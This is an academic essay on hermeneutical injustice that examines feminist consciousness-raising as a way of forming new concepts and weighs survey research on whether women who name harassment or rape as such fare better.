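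Romdenh-Romluc traces the problem to two intuitions that usually go together. One is that hermeneutical injustice lies in the unequal distribution of power over shared concepts, whatever those concepts are. The other is that it lies in the absence of concepts that a society *ought* to have. The cases of Wood and Sanford fit both intuitions. Joe's case fits only the second, and the badger-baiters' case fits only the first. She sees no satisfactory way of combining the two. If only the absence of good concepts counts, somebody has to decide which concepts are good. She does not think truth can settle this, because people partly create the social facts that their concepts describe. In the 1950s, a gay man who denied that he was ill was contradicting the accepted criteria of illness, but we don't think this was a good reason to dismiss him. Nor does she think harm can settle it, because people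 can reasonably disagree about how to weigh harms against benefits.

The requirement that marginalization cause the failure gives a partial answer. We can ask whether the public would have taken up a concept if the group that wanted it had had a fair share in making the shared resources. The public probably would have taken up the concept of sexual harassment, given how readily women in very different jobs recognized it. It probably would still have rejected the EDL's description of itself, which it had heard and did not believe. In 2011 the think tank Demos estimated the EDL's active membership at 25,000 to 35,000, a very small part of the white working class, so newspapers with many more working-class journalists would have had little reason to adopt its view.

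This test does not require us to decide which concepts a society ought to have, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe how people would have talked in a fairer society. It might also admit an objectionable concept that a whole marginalized group supported. Clanchy's amendment does not solve this second problem, since dropping a condition can only admit more cases. Fraser's account of fit would exclude some of them, because it counts only interests that a person ought to avow. But that brings back the judgement that Romdenh-Romluc found no neutral way to make.

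### Whose understanding has the gap?

Fricker sometimes writes as if a gap in collective understanding left everyone equally unable to understand the experience in question. Goetze reviews three critics who took her to mean this. Rebecca Mason (2011) objected that Fricker fails to distinguish the concepts of dominant groups from those of everyone else. According to Romdenh-Romluc, Mason also argued that Wood understood the wrong done to her but had difficulty communicating it to people with more power. Kristie Dotson (2012) likewise thought that Fricker had assumed a single set of resources on which everybody depends. José Medina (2013) read Fricker as pooling the concepts of all groups. On any of these readings, a gap exists only if nobody has the concept, which excludes every group that understands its own experience well but cannot get outsiders to understand it.

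Goetze explains the disagreement with overlapping circles, each representing one community's concepts. Medina takes Fricker's "collective" resource to be everything inside any circle. Mason and Dotson think she has drawn only one circle. Fricker replied in 2016 that she meant the area where all the circles overlap, which contains the meanings that "just about anyone can draw upon" and expect just about anyone else to understand. A concept can be in daily use in one community and still be missing from the overlap.

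The reply is fair to the 2007 book, which already included Sanford's story, and the women who taught Sanford obviously had the concept. It gives less support to Fricker's description of Wood's experience as "barely intelligible, even to her". That description is a claim about one woman's state of mind, and the documents from 1975 don't settle whether it is true.

If a concept is missing from the overlap, we still don't know who has it. Goetze divides the possibilities into six species of hermeneutical injustice:

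| Species | Who has the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Wood, on Fricker's reading |
| Isolation | Only the sufferer | The last member of a dying culture, explaining what hunting means to him |
| Separation | Another group, but not the sufferer or her own group | Sanford before the meeting at MIT |
| Ghettoization | The sufferer and her own group | Black migrants in post-war Britain, who saw themselves as citizens claiming their rights |
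| Exportation | The sufferer and another group, but not her own | Sanford going home to explain it to her husband (imagined) |
| Obstruction | The sufferer, her own group and some others | Sanford once part of the public has accepted the concept (imagined) |

A person can pass from one species to another, as Sanford's three appearances suggest. Goetze also gives the real example of Tyler Ford, a writer who has no gender. At first Ford had never come across the idea of being agender, later learned it from people who used it, and now has to explain it to strangers who find it baffling.

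Some cases don't fit the scheme neatly. Goetze assumes that whenever a group has a concept, all its members have it, and deals with exceptions by drawing the group more narrowly. But then whether someone learned a concept from her own group or from another can depend on how we choose to define the group. Sanford counts as separated because she was a Republican and her teachers were feminists. If we took her group to be young mothers, she would be a member who had not yet heard of the concept. Wood is also hard to classify, because other women in 1975 had partial concepts for treatment like hers, including discrimination.

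### Why hearers do not learn the concept

In four of the six species, the sufferer already has the concept and other people lack it. Oliveira suggests in *Hermeneutic Injustices* that this can happen without anyone behaving badly, because a concept spreads more easily the more groups stand to benefit from it. "Bacteria" began with a few scientists and is now part of basic education because it is useful to almost everyone, while "null hypothesis" has mostly stayed among researchers. If a concept mainly helps one social group, outsiders have little incentive to learn it, so members of the group will find it harder to explain themselves and to have others accept their behaviour as reasonable.

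Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) describes less innocent hearers, members of a dominant group who refuse to adopt concepts that a marginalized group has developed. She calls this wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Dotson calls the resulting wrong "contributory injustice". The hearer keeps to a prejudiced concept when a more accurate one is available, which prevents the speaker from contributing to general understanding. Medina observes that such a hearer also harms himself by missing out on knowledge, though the speaker is the one wronged. Medina's *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* places the responsibility for understanding on many different publics, each of which contains several points of view.

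Refusal fits awkwardly with Fricker's statement that "No agent perpetrates hermeneutical injustice". She could reply that a person who refuses to learn commits some other wrong. Refusal can also be hard to tell from honest disagreement. The judges who ruled against Paulette Barnes and the other early plaintiffs had heard the argument that the plaintiffs' treatment was sex discrimination. Some may have been unwilling to see it, while others may have thought that Congress had not meant the law to cover such treatment. The men in Denise Rush's factory, who yelled "That's sexual harassment!" at everything, are a clearer case of refusal. *Concepts and Contexts Towards a Theory of Hermeneutical Bastardization* deals with a related failure, in which people take up a term and detach it from the concept it originally expressed.

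### When the right concept is already available

Falbo (2022) argues in *Hermeneutical Injustice: Distortion and Conceptual Aptness* that the problem is often a distorting concept people already have, rather than a missing one. She draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who described "controlling images" of Black women such as the "mammy", a devoted domestic servant. People who hold this image misdescribe Black women and also use it as a standard, so they may blame a Black woman who looks for a different kind of work.

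Falbo's main example is the case of Chanel Miller. Brock Turner, a Stanford student and swimmer, sexually assaulted her while she was unconscious. Miller knew that she was a victim of rape, and everyone could understand the accusation. But Turner's father sent the judge a letter mostly about his son's sporting and academic achievements. A friend of Turner's contrasted him with a man who kidnaps a woman on the way to her car: "That is a rapist. These are not rapists." The judge sentenced Turner to six months in jail, and he served three. Falbo thinks the people who excused him relied on the idea of a "golden boy" who can do no wrong and the idea that rapists are monsters or strangers. Following the philosopher Kate Manne, she says they tend to infer that golden boys are not rapists, so this golden boy is not one.

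Turner's defenders had the concept of rape but rejected the idea that it applied to what he did to Miller. Falbo compares them to a person who knows what a fruit is but doesn't realize that an avocado is one. She calls what happened to Miller "positive" hermeneutical injustice because it comes from the presence of a distorting concept. The more familiar kind, which comes from the lack of a concept, she calls "negative".

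Turner was convicted despite his golden-boy image, but the image may have influenced his sentence, as Falbo suggests, and it certainly affected what his supporters wrote. The case might also be one of testimonial injustice, Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credit out of prejudice. Falbo agrees that Miller lost credibility and attributes this to the distorting concepts. The case may also have involved a gap, if a gap means having only ill-fitting concepts, as Clanchy proposes. "Rapist" was ill-fitting for Miller's purposes because some of her hearers drew the wrong conclusions from it. That part of the dispute is largely verbal, and a new word for rape would not have helped her on either description.

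Distorting concepts may mislead sufferers themselves. In *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice*, Dougherty (2023) draws on her experience volunteering at a domestic violence shelter to imagine Clare, whose wife Sarah threatens her and throws things at her. Clare knows that domestic violence is a serious problem and has seen advertisements for agencies that deal with it. But she tells herself that she provoked Sarah, or that Sarah had a bad day at work. Common myths make this easier to believe, such as that the abuser is always a man or that a genuine victim leaves at once. Real people make similar mistakes. Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues found in 2020 that young women and men often noticed controlling behaviour in other couples, but few recognized it in their own relationships.

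Sarah has also made Clare move across the country, and gets angry when Clare tries to make friends. Dougherty concludes that an individual can cause a hermeneutical injustice, even unintentionally, by cutting someone off from people who might have helped her understand her situation. She also denies that the victim must be hermeneutically marginalized, since the prejudice behind the myths, or the abuser's own conduct, can make the harm wrongful. Fricker might answer that isolating Clare is just part of the abuse, but the isolation does separate damage if it stops Clare from recognizing the abuse.

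The philosopher Nicole Dular goes further and argues that adding a concept can also do harm. She calls this hermeneutical excess, and her examples are "nonconsensual sex" and "reverse racism". Some American colleges have used the first term for sex with a person who is unconscious or half conscious, which Dular regards as rape. The term let the colleges treat it as a breach of their honor code, like cheating. People who accept the term may come to think that rape requires an explicit "no", and so understand rape less well than before. Dular thinks no one can excuse the new concept as an oversight, because the better one already existed. She thinks the excess arises because dominant groups have too large a part in making concepts. This may be the same problem that Fricker calls marginalization, since one group's share can hardly be too large unless another's is too small.

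Dular says that these added concepts pick out nothing real, but that can itself be in dispute. She understands racism as a system that disadvantages people of color, so on her view reverse racism does not exist. Someone who uses "racism" for any hostility based on race will disagree, and may think that it is Dular who is pushing out a useful concept. This is Romdenh-Romluc's difficulty again, because someone has to say which concepts deserve a place. The college's term is easier to criticize, because a serious concept already existed for the act and the term put it under a milder rule.

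### Matching the remedy to the failure

Unlike Sanford, who needed a concept, Joe already understands his situation. Even if we extrapolated his wishes by improving his knowledge, as Yudkowsky does with Fred's, he would still want the police to help. Better concepts might improve his chances of getting that help over the phone, but only if the officer drew the right conclusions from them.

Goodwill may not be enough to get people to listen. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Goetze quotes, compares relying on the virtue of individual hearers to relying on charity to relieve mass poverty. She would rather see social groups mix more, with equal access to education and fair representation in professions such as politics and journalism. Displacing a bad concept can be even harder, because the people who use it may benefit from it. Dular suggests correcting it in conversation and keeping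 it out of institutional rules.

The table sets out which failures we could remedy by giving something to the sufferer herself.

| Failure | Remedy | What the sufferer needs to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an adequate concept (Wood, on Fricker's reading) | Invent one | The new concept |
| Others have the concept, but she does not (Sanford) | Spread it | The existing concept |
| She understands, but her hearers do not or will not (Joe) | Get it heard | Nothing; her hearers have to learn |
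| The concept is widely known, but a bad one blocks or corrupts it (Miller, Clare) | Displace the bad one | Nothing, if only others hold the bad concept (Miller); a correction, if she holds it too (Clare) |

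## How does consciousness-raising produce a concept?

Lin Farley's class in Ithaca used a version of consciousness-raising to invent a concept for a harm that had lacked an adequate one. In this practice, which feminists in New York had worked out several years earlier, members of a group compare their personal experiences to find common social causes. Anita Shreve estimated that over 100,000 American women took part in 1973 (cited in Temporary Services' *Consciousness Raising*, 2017).

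The practice got its name at a meeting of New York Radical Women, one of the first women's liberation groups, in early 1968. Anne Forer said that she had only just begun to think of women as an oppressed group, and that the members still had work to do in "raising our consciousness". She gave the example of trying to be attractive, which led women to play dumb, diet, and go without their glasses. Kathie Sarachild had already read and thought a good deal about women's position, but she recalled that the example deepened her understanding of it.

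At the next meeting Peggy Dobbins proposed studying the scientific literature on biological differences between the sexes. Sarachild objected that the group's opponents could always find studies of their own, and that women could learn what they needed from their own lives. The group decided to take up topics such as childhood, jobs and motherhood, starting each time from its members' experiences.

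Sarachild tells this story in a 1973 talk to a conference of airline stewardesses, which she later expanded and published as *Consciousness-Raising*. She had set out the practice in November 1968 in *A Program for Feminist Consciousness-Raising*, an outline for the first national women's liberation conference. Her colleague Carol Hanisch defended it in a February 1969 memo, published as *The Personal Is Political* (1970). All three documents are by advocates, and the 1973 talk is partly a protest against what others had since made of the idea, so they are better evidence of what the founders intended than of what happened in thousands of living-room meetings.

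### From a question to a general claim

A meeting began with a question for everyone. Hanisch's examples include whether a woman would rather have a daughter, a son or no children, and how it affects a couple when the man earns more or less than the woman. The women then went round the room, each answering from her own life. In Sarachild's outline, the women say how they felt at the time and how they feel now, and cross-examination is allowed. She intended the turns to keep the discussion on its subject and to pool the experience of as many women as possible.

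The group then compared the answers, looking for ones that matched and also, as the outline calls for, "finding the common root when different women have opposite feelings and experiences". For example, one woman might be proud that she never argues with her husband and another ashamed that she never argues with hers, though both are avoiding the same quarrel.

At the end of a session, the members tried to sum up and generalize. Some later guidebooks banned generalizations, along with interruptions and tangents. Sarachild thought such rules could defeat the purpose, which she said was to produce "truer" generalizations.

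Members tested these general claims, and any they found in books, against their own further experience. Sarachild compared this to the early scientists' motto "study nature, not books". Members also tested claims through public action. At the group's protest against the Miss America contest in 1968, some women carried signs such as "Miss America Is a Big Falsie". Hanisch thought the signs made the contestants look like the enemy, instead of the men who imposed the standards, and this persuaded her that the group needed a better theory. Some tests took much longer. In 1969 Hanisch wrote that being in the home was no worse than being in the job market, but by 2006 she agreed with Susan B. Anthony that a woman needs "a purse of her own".

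Both founders use the example of playing dumb. In the argument with Dobbins, Sarachild said she had done it because men don't like women who are too smart, and that the others had all done it too. She deduced that a lot of women are smarter than they look. This follows for the women who have done it, but it doesn't answer Dobbins's question about biology, which Sarachild thought nobody could settle while the sexes lived under such different conditions. By the time of Hanisch's memo, the example had become part of a theory called the "pro-woman line". On this theory, women act dumb or giggle to keep a job because they have little power and need a way to get by, not because they are stupid.

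In this case the group produced both a general claim and a concept. The claim is that women play dumb because men dislike clever women. Anyone could have understood it in 1967, and it might be false. The concept is that of a survival tactic, which the group applied to such behaviour. A woman who has this concept can ask whether it also applies to a new case, such as her silence at a dinner party, and she may decide that she was silent only because she was bored.

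### Why feelings counted as evidence

Sarachild's outline starts with feelings. She assumed that feelings depend on what people perceive to be in their interest, so a woman who dreads some occasion may be responding to a threat she has not yet put into words. "Male culture", she wrote, expected people to control their feelings and looked down on women for being led by them. She recommended examining a feeling before deciding whether to control or follow it.

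This is reasonable as long as the examination can find a feeling either justified or unjustified. Fear is good evidence that a woman perceives a threat, and weaker evidence that there is one. The outline allows for both findings, since members are to sort valid fears from invalid ones by looking at the actual conditions of their own and other women's lives. But Sarachild also declares in advance that women who had hysterical fits were responding "correctly" to injustice, which leaves little to find out about them.

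Because members talked about their feelings, critics called the groups therapy. Hanisch wrote her memo in reply to one of these critics, Dottie Zellner, who worked for the same southern civil rights organization. Hanisch objected that therapy assumes someone is sick and looks for a personal cure, whereas "Women are messed over, not messed up!" Sarachild likewise said that members listened to a woman's feelings to analyse the situation of women, not to analyse her. Four decades later, in *Consciousness-Raising and History for Women's Liberation Organizing and Activism*, Sarachild (2014) still insisted that consciousness-raising was "theory", meaning an explanation of the facts, and not therapy.

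The founders were mainly denying that the explanation lay in the woman herself, not that the meetings made members feel better. Hanisch conceded that the groups relieved women of self-blame and gave them a sense of thinking for themselves, and was willing to call this "political therapy".

Not every group kept to the distinction. The Legacy of the Chalice (2013) reprints advice adapted from a pamphlet by Cape Cod Women's Liberation on what to do when a member has an urgent personal problem. She should speak first, and the group should then make her main emotion, such as loneliness or anger, the topic of the meeting, so that she feels the others share her problem. But nearly everyone has been lonely, so a group that chooses such a broad topic will find that its members have something in common whatever her problem was, and will learn little about what caused it. The British feminist Juliet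 Mitchell (1971) complained that some groups never got beyond the small circle, and that lonely women had left home and gone back home.

### What a group can do that a lone thinker cannot

A woman on her own can ask herself Hanisch's questions and form a theory about the answers. But if nobody talks about an experience, she can't discover that it is common. She also can't easily tell whether the cause lies in her or in her situation, because she hasn't observed anyone else in that situation. If she is timid and men ignore what she says in meetings, she will probably blame her timidity. Timidity becomes a poor explanation if a bold woman reports that men ignore her too.

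Comparing their experiences can therefore undermine self-blame, which is often the default explanation for women who know only their own case. Kate Harps, the secretary at the Ithaca speak-out, had blamed her own inability to cope with her boss. Sarachild listed self-blame among the ways women resist consciousness, and Hanisch thought that getting rid of it was the most important therapeutic effect of the meetings.

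Still, an experience can be common without having a social cause. Many new mothers become depressed, and hormones are part of the reason. To show that isolation matters too, a group would need to find out whether mothers with more company suffer less, and it could start by comparing its own members.

The members of a group are also the first to hear a new term, and they can apply it to their own cases and object if somebody stretches it too far. The writer Vivian Gornick, quoted in Freedman's *A New Era of Consciousness Raising* (2013), remembered the joy of women "speaking the same language, making the same analysis". She wrote that they kept meeting for "the pleasure of elaborating the insight and repeating the analysis". That pleasure probably helps keep a new term in use for its first months, but people who enjoy repeating an analysis may be slow to notice where it fails.

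### Bartky and MacKinnon on what the groups learned

In *Toward a Phenomenology of Feminist Consciousness* (1975), the philosopher Sandra Bartky argued that feminists are aware of the same things as other people, but in a different way. A woman who is not a feminist may know that she earns less than men for the same work and think this fair, while a feminist sees it as exploitation. Bartky thought a woman could see her situation this way only once she could imagine a different one, and that contraception and paid work had recently made this possible.

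This may explain why feminist concepts appeared when they did, but it doesn't show that the feminist is right about the pay. Bartky believed that she was, and described raised consciousness as "coming to know the truth about oneself and one's society". Yet she also reported a good deal of what she called category confusion. She wondered whether her timidity at departmental meetings was her own shortcoming or a trait that women typically share, and whether her colleagues ignored a suggestion because it was bad or because she was a woman. In both cases she had the concept of sexism and was unsure only whether it applied. On her account, a feminist may be surer about society in general than about particular incidents in her own life. She is also wary, and someone who expects insults will notice more of the real ones and probably imagine some others.

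Catharine MacKinnon regarded consciousness-raising as feminism's own method, and held that a method determines what counts as evidence and as verification. Lobo, in *Consciousness-Raising* (2026), quotes her account of the groups, which discussed women's lives "in all their momentous triviality". The women learned from what each of them said, from comparing it with what the others said, and from "women's experiences of each other in the group itself". For example, a woman who notices that she talks more freely when no men are present has learned something she might not have thought to put in her testimony. MacKinnon also applied the method to law. According to *Appraising the Impact of Toward a Feminist Theory of the State*, it helped to ground her 1989 book's argument for substantive equality laws.

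If a method includes its own standard of verification, it is hard to see how anyone who doubts the method could check its results. MacKinnon could reply that this is true of every method, including those presented as neutral. Standpoint theorists, whose views Lobo sets out, similarly hold that all inquiry starts from some social position, and that people at the bottom of a hierarchy can be better placed than those at the top to understand parts of it. But we can use what the groups found without settling this. We can investigate whether employers punish women who turn them down through courts and surveys, whoever first raised the question.

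### From a feeling to a shared concept

Neither Bartky nor MacKinnon explains in much detail how a woman gets from a feeling she can't classify to a concept that a stranger could use. Fürst (2023), in *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice*, offers a two-step model.

The victim starts with a phenomenal concept, which picks out an experience by what it is like to have it. She can acquire it just by having the experience and paying attention to it. She can then think "that feeling again", but saying this to someone else won't convey the feeling. Gaile Pohlhaus, who described wilful hermeneutical ignorance, doubts that something only one person can follow is really a concept. But a phenomenal concept lets the victim sort her own experiences, so it is a concept in at least a thin sense.

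In the first step, she talks to others who may have had the same experience. She can compare it to feelings that already have names and say what caused it. If her listeners recognize what she means, they can all begin to think of it as the experience that such behaviour typically causes in women like them. Fürst calls this shared way of thinking about the experience a community relational phenomenal concept, adapting a term from the philosopher David Chalmers. The concept has to stay connected to the feeling, because if a woman reports only that a man tried to kiss her and leaves out the sense of threat, people may think he was flirting.

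The second step is to make the concept available to people who have never had the experience. The women try out existing concepts, such as intimidation and coercion, and see what each one misses. Even a concept they reject can help, as "exploitation" does when it draws attention to the harasser's power. They may then coin a new concept or extend an old one, as people did when they extended "bullying" from schools to workplaces. The resulting concept is public, so someone like Carmita Wood's claims investigator could learn it without having been harassed.

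Fürst illustrates both steps with the meetings in Ithaca, but relies on Susan Brownmiller's memoir and assumes that the women described their feelings and the men's behaviour in roughly this way. The case therefore does not test the model. The second step fits the record well, because the organizers considered and rejected several related words.

The first step is more doubtful, because it seems to require that the women felt much the same. Wood was terrified by her boss at sixteen, whereas Connie Korbel had thought of such episodes as a game she knew how to play. Sarachild's outline handles this better, since under it the group looks for a common root beneath opposite feelings. The main thing Wood and Korbel had in common was how men behaved towards them. Fürst might answer that Korbel had not attended closely to her experience, and does say that women who have lost trust in themselves may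 doubt that their experiences are worth attending to. But then we would need a way to tell inattention from a real difference in feeling, without assuming that anyone who felt like Korbel was not paying attention.

### Selection and influence

Women who were content with their lives had less reason to join a group. In a passage that Lobo quotes, MacKinnon traces the impulse to join to a vague discontent that women somehow connected with being female. She adds that what brought women to the groups is hard to distinguish from what happened there. Members also influenced one another. The sixth woman to answer a question has already heard five answers, and the question itself may have suggested one. Six similar stories from one group are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from women who had never met.

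This selection bias is less of a problem when a group is inventing a concept. Doctors usually first describe a new disease in patients who came to them because they felt ill, and nobody objects that those patients are not a random sample. The bias does harm when a group goes on to say how common something is, as the organizers in Ithaca did with their survey, or what causes it.

MacKinnon replies that laboratory experiments also make it hard to separate assumptions from discoveries. They do, but experimenters take precautions. The groups could have taken some too, for instance by having members write down their answers before anyone spoke, or by inviting women who had no complaint. In Ithaca, secrecy happened to give some protection. Karen Sauvigné recalled that none of the women had told anyone about the incidents before, so they are unlikely to have copied them from one another, though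 they may well have copied the interpretation.

Hanisch wrote in 1969 that when women outside the movement disagreed with its members, the members assumed that those women were "apolitical", not that "there might be something wrong with our thinking". She wanted the movement to listen to them because their views might be as valid as its own.

### Assumptions behind the questions

Ellen Willis, who took part in the New York discussions, argued in *Radical Feminism and Feminist Radicalism* (1984) that the stress on personal experience hid political assumptions the women had made beforehand.

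The founders' documents support her. One of the questions they asked about every topic was who had an interest in maintaining "the oppression in our lives", which presupposes the oppression. Sarachild's list of ways to resist consciousness includes excusing the oppressor, thinking that the traditional role gives one power, and believing that one has found an adequate personal solution. If a woman said that her marriage suited her, the group could attribute this to resistance. It could dismiss almost any contrary testimony in the same way, even though testimony was supposed to be the test of its theories.

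Every inquiry starts from some assumptions, but those of the consciousness-raising groups did not determine all their conclusions. Hanisch reports that most of her group would at first have demonstrated against marriage, make-up and housewives, but that within about ten months they had come to see this as a mistake. Members could also draw opposite conclusions from the same discussions. Ann Snitow recalled in Dissent that, after they had attended the same meetings, a friend felt she could now be a woman without shame, while Snitow felt she no longer had to be a woman.

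Feminists also disagreed about why women put up with so much. Some thought that society had brainwashed them. Redstockings, a New York group to which Sarachild belonged, blamed "continual, daily pressure from men" in its 1969 manifesto, which Leon quotes in *Consequences of the Conditioning Line*. Pooling their experience evidently did not settle the matter, so Willis was right that other beliefs were at work. But their shared assumptions had not settled it in advance either. Only the belief that men oppress women seems to have been at no risk of being rejected.

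People can also adopt a concept from such a group without accepting the group's theory. Judge Richey could rule for Diane Williams in 1976 without believing that all men benefit from the oppression of women.

### Whose experience was common?

Sarachild said in 1973 that the practice rested on the assumption that "most women were like ourselves". Many Black feminists thought this false. The poet Audre Lorde wrote that the largely white groups of the 1960s and 1970s had made little attempt to discuss differences of race, age, class and sexuality, and had developed no way to deal with other women's anger except to avoid it or feel guilty. Replying to the philosopher Mary Daly, Lorde agreed that women of every race are oppressed but denied that their oppression is identical. Kruks (1995) reports that Black feminists made this point even about motherhood and sexual violence, which might seem common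 to all women.

Class made a difference too. Lobo quotes bell hooks on growing up in a small Kentucky town, where Black people crossed the railroad tracks to work as maids and janitors and had to go back across them afterwards. Several women in the New York group wanted to make housework a political issue, complaining that husbands would not do their share. A maid might have the same complaint at home, but she spent much of the day doing another woman's housework for pay. A concept of housework as something wives do for husbands would cover only the work she did at home.

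The founders gave the subject some attention. Several of them had learned to organize in the civil rights movement, and Sarachild's outline includes sessions on oppression "as black people, workers, tenants" and on the members' own privileges, including white skin. Lobo notes that recent historians dispute Lorde's general picture, pointing to the practice's revolutionary origins and its practitioners' readiness to question their own theories. But Sarachild's outline doesn't show that groups held these sessions. The wording of the session on privileges is also odd, since members were to consider how their privileges perpetuate their *own* oppression, rather than how those privileges harm other women.

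Another possible reply is that anybody can use the method. In *An Experience With Worker Consciousness Raising*, Hanisch describes using it to discuss class in a coalition of men and women. The coalition held only one more such meeting before going back to what it called more important things. Separate groups of Black women or factory workers could produce concepts from their own experience, but they could not tell white or middle-class women which of those women's concepts fitted badly unless the groups also talked to one another.

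Standpoint theorists hold that marginalized people see some things more clearly. If they are right, a group of middle-class white women was missing the people with most to teach it. Fürst's model suggests a further loss, because women looking for a new concept have to start from concepts they already know. If Baker is right that Black women's knowledge of racial discrimination helped them see sexual demands at work as discrimination, a group without Black women would have been slower to think of the comparison that eventually won in court.

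## Do people fare better once they have the name?

Wendy Sanford recalled learning that what she had been feeling had a name and wasn't her fault. Since then, researchers have surveyed many thousands of people about harassment, rape and mental illness. Their results bear on whether the harm exists even when the victim has no name for it, whether having the name helps her, and whether it helps other people in her position. The evidence that the harm exists without the name is fairly strong. Whether the name helps the victim is much less clear, because few studies can separate its effect from other differences between people who use it and people who don't.

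Most of these studies do not test what happens when someone acquires a new concept. An American woman who filled in a survey in the 1990s almost certainly knew the phrase "sexual harassment" and had some idea of what it meant, but she may not have interpreted her boss's conduct as a case of it. She was less like Carmita Wood than like the imaginary Clare, who knew what domestic violence was but made excuses for her wife.

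### How many people do not use the label?

Researchers can ask women directly whether they have been sexually harassed at work, or list behaviours and ask which ones they have experienced. *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States* (Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues, 2003) pooled earlier surveys to see how much the choice matters. It drew on more than 86,000 respondents from 55 probability samples, which are selected at random from a known population. On average, 58 per cent of women reported potentially harassing behaviours, but only 24 per cent reported sexual harassment. Convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to reach, gave substantially higher estimates, which is another reason to distrust the 70 per cent from Ithaca.

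About two in five of the women who experienced a listed behaviour called it sexual harassment, assuming that all the women who reported harassment would also have ticked a behaviour on the list. This estimate is rough because the two averages may come from different surveys, but it agrees with earlier research. *Real versus imagined gender harassment* cites a 1999 study by Magley, Hulin, Fitzgerald and DeNardo for the finding that fewer than half of the women who ticked such behaviours called them sexual harassment.

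Part of the gap reflects how broad the lists are, so we shouldn't conclude that the other women were all mistaken. The behaviours are only *potentially* harassing, and a list may include remarks that a particular woman heard once and did not mind.

The gap is harder to explain away in the case of rape. *Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape* (Wilson and Miller, 2016) combined 28 studies of 5,917 women who had experienced something that met the researchers' definition of rape since the age of 14. Researchers typically asked each woman whether specific acts, such as penetration without consent, had happened to her. They then asked whether she had ever been raped, or had her choose a label from a list. On average, 60.4 per cent did not call the experience rape (95 per cent confidence interval: 55.0 to 65.6). Some called it "bad sex" or a "miscommunication".

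The figure varied widely around this average, from 27.6 per cent in one sample to 88.2 per cent in another, and chance explains very little of that range. Some studies also used definitions much wider than the ordinary meaning of rape. One counted any unwanted sexual experience with a dating partner. More than 80 per cent of the women in each of its two samples did not report "sexual abuse or assault", and many of them may have been describing their experience accurately.

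But broad definitions can't explain most of the gap. In the 11 samples where the researchers counted only penetrative sex, oral sex or intercourse, the average was still 56.3 per cent. In the other 19 it was 62.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In college samples, 62.7 per cent of women who had been raped did not acknowledge it as rape, against 50.0 per cent in other samples. Wilson and Miller suggest that this is because the students' experiences were more recent and many women come to acknowledge a rape only gradually. This is plausible, but only five samples came from outside colleges, and very few studies follow the same women over time.

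### Harm without the label

A woman can suffer from harassment without calling it that. *Antecedents and consequences of sexual harassment in organizations* tested a model in which harassment affects job satisfaction, anxiety, depression and physical health. Data from women at a large utility company generally supported the model. *Sexual Harassment in Organizations* quotes a psychological definition from Fitzgerald and colleagues that also doesn't require the recipient to call the behaviour harassment. It covers unwanted sex-related behaviour that she finds offensive, threatening or more than she can cope with.

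Magley and colleagues tested the effect of the label more directly and found that harassed women reported worse outcomes whether or not they called their experience harassment. In *Labeling sexual harassment in the military*, Munson (2001) replicated and extended this work with about 28,000 men and women. Munson used discriminant analysis, which looks for the combination of scores that best separates one group from another. If the label caused most of the harm, people who used it should differ from people who had similar experiences but did not use it. If the behaviour caused the harm, both groups should differ from people who had not been harassed.

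These results are good evidence that the harm exists without the name. They also count against the suspicion that women were content until feminists taught them to see themselves as victims, since the women who had not adopted the feminist label were doing badly too. But they do not support the claim that the label makes a harassed woman feel better.

### Why comparing the two groups is not enough

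Studies disagree on whether women who have been raped fare better if they acknowledge it as rape. Wilson and Miller cite two studies in which women who did so had more post-traumatic symptoms than women who did not. Many other studies found that acknowledged survivors had fewer difficulties, or that acknowledgement made no difference. Littleton, Rhatigan and Axsom (2007), in *Unacknowledged Rape*, concluded only that unacknowledged rape "may have distressing consequences".

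The main difficulty is that women are more likely to acknowledge violent assaults, which probably do more damage whether or not they are acknowledged. Suppose that the extra violence adds an average of ten points to the symptom scores of women who acknowledge a rape, and that acknowledging it takes ten points off. The two groups would have the same average score, and a researcher comparing them would wrongly conclude that acknowledgement does nothing. If acknowledgement took off only five points, it would appear to do harm. The same problem might affect the studies of harassment if women tend to use the label for the worst incidents.

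Researchers can adjust for violence, but other differences would remain. Acknowledged rapes may have happened longer ago, so the women have had more time to recover and to work out what happened. Wilson and Miller also point out that a woman may avoid the word "rape" because she blames herself, and self-blame may contribute to her depression. Calling the event rape would not necessarily stop her from blaming herself. The most useful study would interview women soon after an assault and again over several years, to see whether their symptoms changed after they adopted the label. Wilson and Miller called for more studies that follow women over time, since most earlier studies had measured everything at a single point.

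The case that the label helps women get help is stronger. According to Wilson and Miller, survivors who do not label the event as rape are unlikely to report it to the authorities, seek medical or psychological treatment, or tell people in their lives that someone has victimized them. The label probably contributes to this difference, since a woman who thinks of the event as a miscommunication has little reason to report it to the police. But violence may again explain part of the difference, because a woman with visible injuries has more reason to see a doctor and a better chance that the police will believe her.

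Women who do complain do not always benefit, either. A third of the women in the Ithaca survey who complained officially said they were penalized for it. *Real versus imagined gender harassment* raises the possibility that women who label an incident harassment are readier to confront the harasser, but adds that researchers knew little about the effects of labelling. If they are, whether they benefit from doing so depends heavily on how their employers react.

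### What the groups did for their members

Consciousness-raising groups seem a better place to look for the benefits of a new concept, since they were trying to produce one. In *Feminist consciousness raising, self-concept, and depression*, Weitz interviewed and surveyed 73 Connecticut women who had registered for such groups, before and after they took part. She also observed three groups for 10 to 16 weeks. Her results suggest that the groups can increase a woman's sense of control and reduce her self-blame, which may in turn raise her self-esteem and reduce depression. These results give some research support to Carol Hanisch's similar claim about self-blame, which she made as an advocate in 1969.

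Weitz is right to word this cautiously, because before-and-after scores cannot show how the same women would have felt if they had stayed at home. People often join groups at a low point, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway. The nationwide survey in *Factors Influencing Women's Participation In Consciousness-Raising Groups* (1983) gives some reason to worry about this. The most important reason women gave for joining was to examine women's roles and experiences, but psychological help mattered more to those with more symptoms and to housewives and mothers.

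Even if the groups did help, the new concepts may not have been the reason. Members also got regular company, a turn to speak, and an evening away from home. Sanford's depression, for example, was partly due to isolation, so a weekly meeting might have helped her whatever its members called her condition. To find out, a researcher would need to compare consciousness-raising with a group that offered the same company but no new concepts for describing its members' experiences.

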